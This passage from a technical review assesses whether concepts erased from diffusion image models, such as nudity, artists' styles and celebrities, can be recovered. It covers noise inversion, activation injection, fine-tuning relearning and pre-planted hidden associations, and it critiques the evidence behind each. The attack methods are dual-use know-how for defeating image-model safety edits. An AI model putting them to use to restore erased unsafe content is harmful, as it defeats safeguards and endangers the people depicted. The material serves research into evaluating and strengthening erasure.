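| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Task Vector | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |

For UCE and ESD-x, the combination recovers objects slightly more often than a learned word does, without changing the original prompt. STEREO again looks safe under each test alone but less safe under the combination. Like the noise test, this test searches over 24 settings, and the classifier adds its own information about the target.

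To compare the methods, the team also prompted each model for the target at successive stages of erasure. With ESD, the images changed abruptly from the target to a variety of images much like those the model generates without a prompt. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the target gradually deteriorated and drifted towards a neighbouring concept. This fits the distinction between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. But Task Vector, which looks like removal here and in the completion test, still produced the target in 30.2% of images under the classifier push. Lu and colleagues treat the distinction as loose, and most of the methods they tested look closer to avoidance.

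### Working back from a picture to its starting noise

All the tests so far begin with random noise. But if the sampler adds no further randomness, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so we can use image inversion to search for the noise that leads to a particular image of the target. If such a noise exists for the erased model, the model can produce the image, even if nobody would ever draw that noise by chance.

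In principle, inversion is just the DDIM step run backwards. With $\sigma_t=0$, rearranging the step gives

$$z_t=C_1\,z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c),$$

$$C_1=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}},\qquad C_2=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-C_1\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} .$$

The two coefficients are known, but $z_t$, the noisier latent we are looking for, appears on both sides because the network predicts the noise in $z_t$ from $z_t$ itself. A correct $z_t$ is therefore a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the right-hand side returns the same $z_t$.

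The usual shortcut is to give the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, since neighbouring latents are similar. The error per step is small, but it accumulates. In a made-up example where the latents are single numbers, $C_1=0.9$, $C_2=0.3$ and the network always predicts half its input. Starting from $z_{t-1}=1$, the exact answer satisfies $z_t=0.9+0.15\,z_t$, so $z_t\approx1.059$. The shortcut gives $0.9+0.15=1.05$, which is less than 1% too low. If every step has the same relative error, the result after 50 steps is about a third too small.

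A prompt that describes the picture helps to keep ordinary inversion accurate. With an erased model, however, naming the target sets off the very response that the erasure put there. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, therefore use an empty prompt and deal with the accumulated error directly. At each noise level, they begin with the shortcut's answer and adjust $z_t$ by 25 gradient steps to reduce

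$$\big\|C_1\,z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\big\|^2 ,$$

which is zero at a fixed point. An earlier version, TINA, did only this.

TINA+ adds a constraint on the path from image to noise, because the unconstrained search could reconstruct pictures even from a network with random weights. When a latent with $D$ entries gets noisier in the normal way, its squared length should average

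$$\bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D .$$

The search penalizes a latent that falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose latents have 16,384 entries, a latent can fall about 11% below it at full noise without penalty. The team also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the shortcut barely changes the latent, and instead adds the right amount of random noise to the image.

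The target images come from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues invert each one through the erased model, then use that model to generate an image from the resulting noise, again with an empty prompt. They run the output through a classifier.

### How often inversion brings the target back

Across eight methods for erasing nudity, Xiang and colleagues report an average recovery rate of 91.74%. The best text-based test, UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged 57.48%. The gap is widest for the methods that withstand text searches best, as this comparison shows (in per cent, with UDA standing for UnlearnDiffAtk):

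| Target | ESD: UDA | ESD: TINA+ | AdvUnlearn: UDA | AdvUnlearn: TINA+ | STEREO: UDA | STEREO: TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76.1 | 86.4 | 23.2 | 92.4 | 25.4 | 97.5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 32 | 60 | 2 | 68 | 0 | 46 |
| Church | 66 | 90 | 8 | 92 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 32 | 74 | 8 | 80 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 58 | 84 | 16 | 88 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench | 46 | 64 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 66 |
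| Taylor Swift | 98 | 96 | – | – | 0 | 94 |
| Elon Musk | 100 | 98 | – | – | 0 | 46 |
| Adam Lambert | 92 | 94 | – | – | 0 | 64 |

The contrast is sharpest for celebrities. After erasure with STEREO, five text-based tests never brought back any of the three people, while TINA+ brought back Swift in 94% of images, Lambert in 64% and Musk in 46%. There were 50 images per person, and an image counted only if a celebrity detector found a face and ranked the right person first.

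Textual inversion worked about as poorly against STEREO as the prompt searches did. Pham, Marshall and colleagues' version recovered Van Gogh's style in 4% of cases, tench in 2% and nudity in 16.9%, well below TINA+ for each concept. So STEREO does block much of the recovery through text, as Yin and colleagues had found, but it doesn't stop TINA+.

TINA+ loses its advantage against weaker erasures. After Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches for 98% of prompts and TINA+ for 92%. After SPM, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style 88% of the time and TINA+ 74%. The nudity percentages fit 118 test images for TINA+ and 142 prompts for UnlearnDiffAtk, so the two tests didn't use exactly the same cases.

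The high recovery rate in the AdvUnlearn columns was nearly guaranteed. AdvUnlearn usually leaves the U-Net unchanged and TINA+ uses an empty prompt, so the erasure can affect the result only through the edited encoder's output for that prompt.

This makes AdvUnlearn a rough stand-in for running TINA+ on an unedited U-Net. TINA+'s success rate for Van Gogh's style is 68% on AdvUnlearn and 46% on STEREO. For tench, it is 80% on AdvUnlearn and 64% on ESD. These differences amount to 11 and 8 images out of 50. They suggest that some edits disturb what TINA+ relies on, but not nearly enough to make the target unreachable. For nudity, STEREO's rate is slightly above AdvUnlearn's.

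TINA+'s rates also vary surprisingly little between methods. For churches, they range from 78% to 94% across eight methods, compared with 4% to 98% for UnlearnDiffAtk. This may be because all eight methods leave the model's knowledge of churches almost equally intact, or because the outcome depends more on the supplied picture than on the model. The outputs do closely resemble the supplied pictures, which limits the practical threat from TINA+ because anyone using it must already have a picture of what they want.

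Inversion had produced similar results before TINA. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) reports that erased models can still generate high-quality images of the erased concept from certain starting noise, and that many different starting points lead to any one such image. The paper concludes that removing a concept completely "may be intractable" because the space of starting noise is so vast.

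The near-zero rates for plain prompts suggest that ordinary sampling seldom produces such starting points. Rusanovsky measured their likelihood under the usual Gaussian distribution and found that it overlaps with that of noise for images outside the erased concept, so they are not outliers by this measure. But the likelihood of Gaussian noise depends only on the sum of its squared entries, and noise with a faint imprint of a church could have a normal sum. The energy constraint in TINA+ also depends only on this sum, so neither check measures how often a random draw would lead to the target.

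Another benchmark, *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026), tested inversion on a broader set of everyday classes. For nearly every class, more than half of the images showed the target when the tester had the erased model's weights and the prompt was empty or just "image". With an empty prompt, the rate stayed above half for most classes even in a black-box setting.

### Pushing on the activations

Researchers can also leave the prompt and the noise unchanged and alter the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called SAE-Audit. The procedure requires both the original and the edited model, and it uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature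 and ideally stands for something recognisable, such as fur or wheel spokes.

For an erased cat, the audit works like this:

1. The team writes pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with a cat and one with a dog. They keep the cases in which the original model draws the cat only when asked, and the edited model fails to draw it.
2. They find the parts of the U-Net where the original model's activations differ most between the two prompts, and train an SAE on the original's activations there.
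3. They measure how much each feature responds to the change from dog to cat, in both models. The best candidates are features that respond strongly and consistently in the original but much less in the edited model.
4. They take the top few dozen features, at the strengths they had in the original, and add them to the edited model's activations at every step and every position in the image.

In the third step, each feature gets a score of $A(1-R)$. $A$ is the size of its average response in the original model divided by how much that response varies between cases, and $R$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the response that survives the edit. The fourth step is simpler than the machinery suggests. The procedure adds back whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the encoder cancels out and the new activation is

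$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi).$$

The vector $\pi$ holds the chosen features' strengths, $W_d$ is the SAE's dictionary, $\sigma$ undoes an earlier rescaling element by element, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. None of these depends on the current image, so the audit adds one constant vector per layer. The SAE is used only to choose that vector. In one case, the audit recovered the target just as well with a deliberately much worse dictionary.

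They tested the fixed vector on new scenes. As a control, they assigned the same strengths to an equal number of other, randomly chosen features. If any change of that strength could bring the cat back, the random vector should too.

Shi and colleagues covered 13 concepts and six methods, including SDErasure, which has not come up before. Here is the recovery rate for nine of the concepts, in per cent, with a dash where the model and concept did not qualify for the audit:

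| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Seurat's style | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Monet's style | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 |
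| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |

The random vectors recovered the target in at most 14% of images, except in the SDErasure model, where they brought back bicycles 44% of the time. That makes the model's 81% recovery rate with the team's chosen features much less impressive than the other bicycle results. In all other cases, the high rates depend on which features the team chose, because random vectors of comparable strength did not reproduce them.

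The audit used two ways of choosing layers, and the table shows the stronger result for each entry. Picking the stronger result raises the reported rates, so Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. It also makes Monet's row of zeros more convincing, because neither way of choosing layers produced any recoveries.

The bicycle and Monet results are at opposite extremes, perhaps partly because of what the concepts look like. A constant vector applied everywhere in the image seems well suited to concepts with distinctive parts or a repeated texture. Seurat painted in small dots, which such a vector could spread over the whole canvas, and his style came back much more readily than Monet's or Van Gogh's. Shi and colleagues found that some recovered images contained only textures or parts associated with the target, without the whole object in its scene. A detector may count those images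 as successes.

The detector may also have missed a partial return, because it recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the original model's images, the lowest figure for any of the 13 concepts. A different vector, or the same one applied more strongly, might have brought the style back.

The gap between the two forms of ESD is easier to explain. Cats came back in 74% of images after ESD-x but only 10% after ESD-u, and fire hydrants came back in 69% and 18%, respectively. ESD-x leaves the layers outside cross-attention intact, so they can process the missing signal as they did in the original model once it is restored. After ESD-u, the signal has to pass through altered layers. But the bicycle returned every time after ESD-u, so editing those layers doesn't guarantee protection.

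An audit that fails to recover a concept is not good evidence that the concept is gone. With SAE-Audit, Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of images from each of the three models that qualified, including both forms of ESD. With TINA+, it returned in 60% of cases after ESD. The studies used different detectors and pictures, but a gap this wide suggests that SAE-Audit's low figures for styles partly reflect the limits of using a single fixed vector.

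## Does the concept return when the model is changed after erasure?

In the tests so far, the model's weights did not change after the erasure. But people who download a model often fine-tune it, for example on their own drawings or on photographs of a friend, and each update can change weights that the erasure had set. If the concept then returns, the content of the new data matters, because training on pictures of the target may simply have taught the model the concept again. A return can also result from tampering before the erasure.

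### Further training on other things

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven erasure methods by fine-tuning the erased models on pictures that left out the target. ESD, UCE, MACE and SalUn are familiar. SDD and EraseDiff fine-tune the model to treat the target's prompt like no prompt at all, and SHS picks out influential weights and retrains them, much as SalUn does. There were four tasks on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

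- They erased 100 celebrities, then trained on 250 generated pictures of ten others.
- They erased Iron Man, then trained on nine other characters, including Gandalf and Daffy Duck.
- They erased automobiles, ships and birds together, then trained on 40 pictures of eight other things, such as trout and roses.
- They erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, then used I2P prompts that had never produced an inappropriate image in ten samples.

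The extra training lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA, which leaves the existing weights alone and trains small add-on matrices. For UCE they fine-tuned all the weights, because LoRA had brought nothing back. The table gives the recovery rate before and after this training, in per cent:

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
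| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff is the clearest case. Its model drew almost none of the erased objects, but after training on trout and roses, it drew them nearly every time. SalUn's 91.3% for objects is much weaker evidence because the erasure had hardly worked. The same is true of UCE's result on unsafe content. The Iron Man figures are rough (MACE's 26.7% has a stated uncertainty of 16.7 points). The paper describes a modest return for MACE on all four tasks, but MACE's rate for objects fell.

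The team repeated three of the tasks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. With ESD, recognition of the erased celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% when the model was changed after erasure, but Iron Man did not return. With UCE, celebrity recognition again barely changed.

Erased concepts can return after little fine-tuning. In a smaller test on a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, 1,000 LoRA steps on only 50 pictures of other people led to 16% resurgence. With 250 pictures, 20 steps led to 12%. Resurgence increased with more pictures or more steps.

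The new images always show the same kind of thing as the target, so the abstract overstates the difference when it calls them "seemingly unrelated". The prompts also share wording, with "A portrait of" followed by a name appearing in both the celebrity training data and the test. In the graded prompts of Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, ESD's erasure seemed tied to familiar phrases, so training the model to respond properly to the same phrase could weaken the erasure. The table doesn't show the effect of training on a thousand pictures of a different kind of thing, such as mountains.

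Other work suggests that the problem is wider than this design. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes image models relearning behaviour that developers had suppressed. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on harmless data alone can make models nearly as harmful as they were before erasure. *SPQR* (2025), which presents a benchmark that includes tasks such as turning photographs into cartoons, notes that users may not notice the change because the model gets better at the new task, and they take this as a sign that the training went well.

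Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that erased objects could appear when the prompt asked for something else. After MACE had erased automobiles and four other objects, further training led the model to produce a car for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Such errors occurred for only 0.3% of 2,000 prompts (six images) when MACE had erased three objects, and 0.4% (eight images) when it had erased five. The count includes prompts that produced an erased object only after the further training, but doesn't subtract those that did so only before it, so random variation could explain some of these cases.

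### What makes a return likely

The kind of edit seems to matter most. UCE resists later training far better than the methods that fine-tune, and a short calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the new training changes a cross-attention matrix $W$ directly. A training prompt with embedding $e_k$ changes it by $-\eta\,\delta_k e_k^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For the erased name, with embedding $e$, the output then moves by

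$$\Delta W\,e=-\eta\sum_k (e_k^{\top}e)\,\delta_k .$$

The overlap $e_k^{\top}e$ is rarely zero, so training on other people also changes the output for the erased name. But it moves that output only in directions that help the model fit the new pictures. Pictures of Kristen Stewart contain no information about Jennifer Aniston's face, so if UCE has redirected "Jennifer Aniston" to "person", little in the new training would point her name back to her own face.

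If an edit damages famous faces in general, however, the new training may repair that damage for erased and kept celebrities alike. This is a conjecture, but it would fit ESD, which badly damaged the kept celebrities in the sequential test by Wu and colleagues. It would also fit another result from *Unstable Unlearning*, in which the return grew with the number of erased concepts for ESD but not noticeably for the other six methods.

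Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. They argue that in most fine-tuning methods, one part of the loss keeps pushing the model away from the target concept without converging, while another part, which protects retained concepts, keeps the weights close to the original. The erased model therefore stops on a slope instead of at a minimum, and ordinary training can move it back toward the original.

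Their test, called DiMRA (Diffusion Model Relearning Attack), is nothing more than ordinary training on data without the target. For styles, they used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then trained the model on pictures in the other styles. Here is how often Van Gogh's style came back, in per cent, depending on how long the erasure itself had lasted:

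| Method | 1,000 erasure steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| ESD | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| SalUn | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| SHS | 60 | 35 | 12 |

Every rate was 2% or lower before this extra training, so the plain test could not have distinguished ESD from SalUn. Yet one erasure was nearly useless against later training, while the other, given 5,000 steps, mostly held. The slope explanation doesn't easily account for this difference, because Yuan and colleagues put all five methods in the same group of losses that don't settle.

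The new training pictures came from the original, unedited model, but the attacker is supposed to generate them with the erased model. This substitution is fair only if the erased model still draws everything except the erased concept as well as the original does. If it doesn't, the test is harsher than the real threat, because training on the original model's pictures also passes on some of that model's behaviour. The images in *Unstable Unlearning* were also generated, so the same concern applies if the original model made them.

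*Unstable Unlearning* also contains a proof that some return is inevitable whenever the gradients of the new data overlap with the erased concept. It concerns a linear model that predicts the noise in $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ as $Wx_t$. The concept occupies a set of directions $C$, and erasure means that $W$ has no output there, so $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ projects onto $C$. If the new data's gradients span $S$, the bound is

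$$\|P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\|_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S).$$

This doesn't support the claim. The matrix $P_SP_CP_S$ sends every direction perpendicular to $S$ to zero, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero unless $S$ and $C$ both fill the whole space. In any realistic case, the bound therefore only requires the gradient to be at least zero.

We can also compute the gradient exactly. The full gradient is $2(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of $x_t$. Setting $P_CW=0$ leaves

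$$P_C\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C .$$

The weights along $C$ start to change whatever the new images show, because the added noise has a component in every direction and the model must learn to predict it. If the new data contain nothing along $C$, the best prediction is that everything in that direction is noise, and the sampler removes it. The weights along $C$ then recover without the concept returning. This proof doesn't explain the experimental results, though those results don't depend on it.

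### Further training on the target

Someone who wants an erased concept back will probably train the model on that concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD or UCE had erased one of ten ImageNet objects or one of five painters' styles. They used either 500 steps of DreamBooth or about 200 steps of a procedure that reverses ESD. DreamBooth, a popular way to personalise image models, fine-tunes the weights on a small set of pictures together with a rare word that comes to stand for them.

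The results for objects, as the share of images that ResNet-50 recognised (in per cent, averaged over the ten objects), were:

| Erasure | Unedited model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the ten objects in its table average 48.8%.)

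DreamBooth averaged 245 seconds on one consumer graphics card and reversed ESD averaged 369 seconds, with neither taking more than seven minutes. Liu and Zhang timed them only on the cassette player, which even the unedited model rarely generates well, but the number of steps was about the same for every object.

Some objects had odd results that the averages don't show. After UCE, golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth lowered this to 15.0%. Chain saws went from zero to 98.5%, above the unedited model's 77.25%. DreamBooth can teach a model things it has never seen, so a score above the original's probably includes some new learning from the supplied pictures.

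Reversed ESD looks more impressive, as it restored ESD's objects to within two points of the original average. It trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big],$$

where $c$ is the target prompt, such as "a photo of a church", $c^*$ is a broader one, such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Which network makes these predictions is unclear. The formula uses the symbol $\theta$, while the paper calls the erased weights $\theta'$, yet elsewhere the text refers to signals within the erased models.

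The experiment's meaning depends on which model makes the predictions. If the erased model makes them, adding a positive multiple of the difference in brackets should push the model further from churches, because ESD trains that difference to point away from the target. If the original model makes them, the procedure copies the original's knowledge into the erased model, and anyone able to do that already has a model that draws churches. The close match with the original's scores makes it plausible that the original model was used.

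For styles, Liu and Zhang measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and a description of the style. The average fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after ESD, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217. DreamBooth raised the average to 0.666 and the score for Caravaggio to 0.971. Matching pictures and captions usually score around 0.3 in the other experiments, so the DreamBooth scores are very unlikely to be on the same scale and shouldn't be taken to mean that the styles came back stronger than before erasure.

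The theory in *Erased or Dormant?* is a proposition without a numerical bound. It assumes that erasure reduces the target's probability to exactly zero for a limited set of prompts, and that some small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, makes the probability positive. It concludes that the concept was never genuinely removed. But the proposition assumes that such a change exists, which is what one would want to prove, and it doesn't specify how small the change must be. A model that had never seen a church but could quickly learn to generate one would also meet the condition.

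### Restoring several concepts at once

*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the U-Net's weights, though it describes this as rebuilding the model's latent space. For each erased concept, the method trains on three pictures for 1,000 steps with the ordinary denoising loss, using the concept's own prompt. The text encoder stays fixed.

The method adds a loss term and a classifier to plain fine-tuning. The loss pushes the noise predictions for different concepts to be perpendicular to one another, so that restoring one concept interferes less with the others. During sampling, the method accepts a latent only if a small classifier gives the wanted concept the highest probability.

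In one test, UCE, RECE or SPEED had erased four of the ten ImageNet objects together. These are the recognition rates before and after LURE, in per cent:

| Object | Unedited | UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 95.2 | 0.0 → 92.0 | 0.0 → 79.8 | 0.6 → 95.8 |
| French horn | 100.0 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 99.0 | 1.2 → 100.0 |
| Golf ball | 95.2 | 0.2 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 85.8 | 42.2 → 99.8 |
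| Parachute | 96.2 | 0.0 → 95.8 | 0.0 → 81.4 | 1.4 → 99.4 |

In the experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues, UCE's erasure held when the model was trained on other things, but here training on three pictures per object undid it completely. Resistance to one kind of training did not carry over to the other. Scores for the other objects mostly held, though gas pumps fell by 6 to 13 points, depending on the erasure method.

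The sampling check inflates the rates because it discards pictures that fail. In another test, Sun and colleagues restored three objects together with the check turned off. The rate fell from 95.8% to 78.2% for parachutes and from 69.6% to 36.2% for tench, but hardly changed for English springers. Plain joint fine-tuning, with neither addition, reached only 9.6% for springers and 13.2% for tench. So restoring several concepts from a few pictures is harder than it appears from the main table. Someone who needs only one of them could avoid the interference between targets.

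### A connection planted before the erasure

Someone may have altered the model before the operator received it. *Erased but Not Forgotten* finds that a hidden association between some input and the target concept can survive erasure if it was planted in the model beforehand. The target's name then no longer produces the target, but the other input still does.

Blocking one phrase can leave another that still works, as in the made-up layer with two inputs. An outsider who plants a route chooses its phrase and has a strong incentive to make it hard to guess. Searches for prompts might find that phrase, or they might find other weaknesses first and miss it.

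Such a failure depends on a route that somebody deliberately created, so it isn't evidence that ordinary erasure leaves ordinary concepts intact. It mainly concerns operators who erase concepts from a model obtained from a stranger. Starting from a checkpoint with a known history would help them more than a stronger erasure.

### Erasing with later training in mind

Several newer methods try to make the erasure last. ResAlign, the method from Li and colleagues, adds the expected effect of later training to the erasure loss:

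$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{FT})-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model denoises harmful pictures badly, $R$ penalises changes to ordinary outputs, and $\theta_{FT}$ is the weights after fine-tuning. The term in brackets is the harmful ability that fine-tuning restores.

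The difficulty is to find out how a change in today's weights would affect the weights after fine-tuning. Tracing this through every training step takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead assume that the fine-tuned model stays close to its starting point and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta')+\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

The gradient is zero at the minimum, and differentiating that condition gives the linear system $(H+I)\,x=b$ for the wanted gradient $x$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and $b$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ at the fine-tuned weights. With a single weight, $x=b/(1+h)$. If $h$ is large, fine-tuning determines that weight almost regardless of where it started, so setting it carefully beforehand achieves little. ResAlign solves the system by repeating $x\leftarrow b-Hx$ a few times. It also trains against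 many simulated combinations of data, fine-tuning methods and settings.

Li and colleagues report that ResAlign stayed safer than earlier methods across the datasets and fine-tuning methods they tried, and remained effective when some of the new data were harmful. The approximation works best for short fine-tuning, because long training moves the model far from its starting point and the derivation no longer holds. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is also a denoising loss with its sign reversed, a kind of objective that Yuan and colleagues criticize because it never converges.

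*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposed simulating later training during erasure. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a rival method, argues that meta-unlearning makes later training damage the model, even when that training is legitimate. It also reports that meta-unlearning takes about two hours on a large graphics card, while its own method takes six minutes on a consumer one.

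Projected gradient unlearning relies on the same algebra as the calculation for UCE. Training changes a layer's weights only along the inputs that the layer receives. If the erasure edits only directions that retained concepts don't use, later training on those concepts can't change the edit. The paper calls this a guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The guarantee can hold only while the new data stay within the directions that retained concepts use, and pictures of the erased concept are the obvious exception.

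Yuan and colleagues counter their own attack with DiMUM (Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization), which pairs the target's prompt with pictures of something else and trains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss. For example, the model learns to generate abstract paintings when prompted with "Van Gogh". Because this loss can converge, the weights should end near a new minimum, and further ordinary training should be less likely to move them back.

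DiMRA recovered Van Gogh's style in 17% of images after 1,000 steps of DiMUM and 2% after 2,000, compared with 78% and 39% for SalUn. The team also erased five classes, one at a time, from a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. After each erasure, they trained the model on the other nine classes for 60,000 steps. The highest recovery rate during that training, averaged over the five classes, was 51% for SalUn and 14% for DiMUM. Both methods used the same replacement class and 20,000 erasure steps, so the comparison gives some support to the argument about settling.

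At 14%, the concept still returns, and the figure was higher for animals, reaching 25% for cats. Doubling the erasure to 40,000 steps brought birds, cats and deer below 6%. But DiMRA uses no pictures of the target, so these results don't show whether DiMUM would withstand DreamBooth or LURE. Someone with three Van Gogh paintings could train the model on them directly, and if they chose a different word for his style, DiMUM's new meaning for his name wouldn't prevent this.

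## Does a recovered image prove that the model had kept the concept?

Many of the highest recovery rates come from tests that supply information about the target, such as pictures of it, signals from the original network, or a classifier trained to recognise it. When the concept appears in such a test, it may have come from the model, from the test, or partly from each. The source may not matter to an operator who only wants to prevent such images, but it matters a lot for the claim that erasure hides a concept and leaves the knowledge of it in the weights.

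To tell whether a recovered image shows that the model had kept the concept, we would need to know how often the same test succeeds on a model that never learned it. If the test succeeds with probability $p_1$ on a model that kept the concept and $p_0$ on one that never had it, a successful recovery multiplies the odds that the concept was kept by $p_1/p_0$. With $p_1$ at 90%, the odds rise 45-fold if $p_0$ is 2%, but only 1.125-fold if $p_0$ is 80%. Most of the recovery experiments report nothing that could serve as an estimate of $p_0$.

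### What the tests bring with them

Textual inversion was an odd choice for detecting old knowledge, because it is normally used to introduce a new concept. *Inversion-Based Style Transfer with Diffusion Models* (2022) notes that three to five pictures are enough for this. In their tests of erased models, Pham, Marshall and colleagues used six pictures for a style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object.

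Some of their results suggest that these example pictures added information by specifying the target better than its name did. The raters found the recovered styles closer to the artists' real work than the unedited model's attempts were. After ESD had erased churches, the learned word produced a recognisable church in 87.4% of images, compared with 79.6% when the unedited model was asked for one. But a learned embedding has only 768 numbers, far too few to store 30 photographs, so the network must provide most of the detail.

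Image inversion supplies much more information. The starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 values, as many as the compressed image, and the search fits all of them to a single image. According to *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024), inversion with enough steps can in theory perfectly reconstruct any source image from a starting point that contains all its features.

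Shi and colleagues raise this objection to their own activation test, SAE-Audit. They accept that the edited model may be building the target concept from what it receives, because both the dictionary and the injected values carry information about the target from the original model. The injected vector could even produce the concept when the prompt does not mention it.

Their random vectors don't answer this objection. They show that not every vector of that size can produce a cat, but nobody would expect a vector with no information about cats to do so. The same is true of another of their controls, which injected the vector for a different concept. Across 67 pairs of concept and erasure method, the right vector recovered the target in 40% of images on average, the wrong concept's vector in 4%, and random vectors in 2%. We would see this pattern whether the right vector reactivates knowledge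 the model kept or adds information the model lacks.

Training a model on images of the erased concept is the clearest case in which recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept it. Pham, Marshall and colleagues excluded this from their own test because it would be a trivial way to undo an erasure. DreamBooth can teach a model to draw somebody's dog, so restoring an erased breed of dog by training on a few pictures doesn't show that the model had kept it.

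### The random-network control

Xiang and colleagues ran the most direct check of an inversion test. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a U-Net with random weights, which cannot know anything about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift, and tried to recover both from it. They used 50 pictures for each target. Similarity here compares the features that DINOv2, a separate image model, finds in the output and in the supplied picture, and higher means more alike:

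| Inversion through a random U-Net | Van Gogh: recovered (%) | Van Gogh: similarity | Taylor Swift: recovered (%) | Taylor Swift: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48 | 0.725 | 86 | 0.695 |
| TINA | 60 | 0.769 | 88 | 0.730 |
| TINA, with random noise replacing the first steps | 28 | 0.633 | 60 | 0.588 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0.434 | 0 | 0.400 |

TINA, the earlier version of TINA+, "recovered" Van Gogh's style from an untrained network 60% of the time, the same rate at which TINA+ recovered it from a model treated with ESD. A high recovery rate from unconstrained inversion, the kind TINA uses, is therefore not evidence that a model kept the concept.

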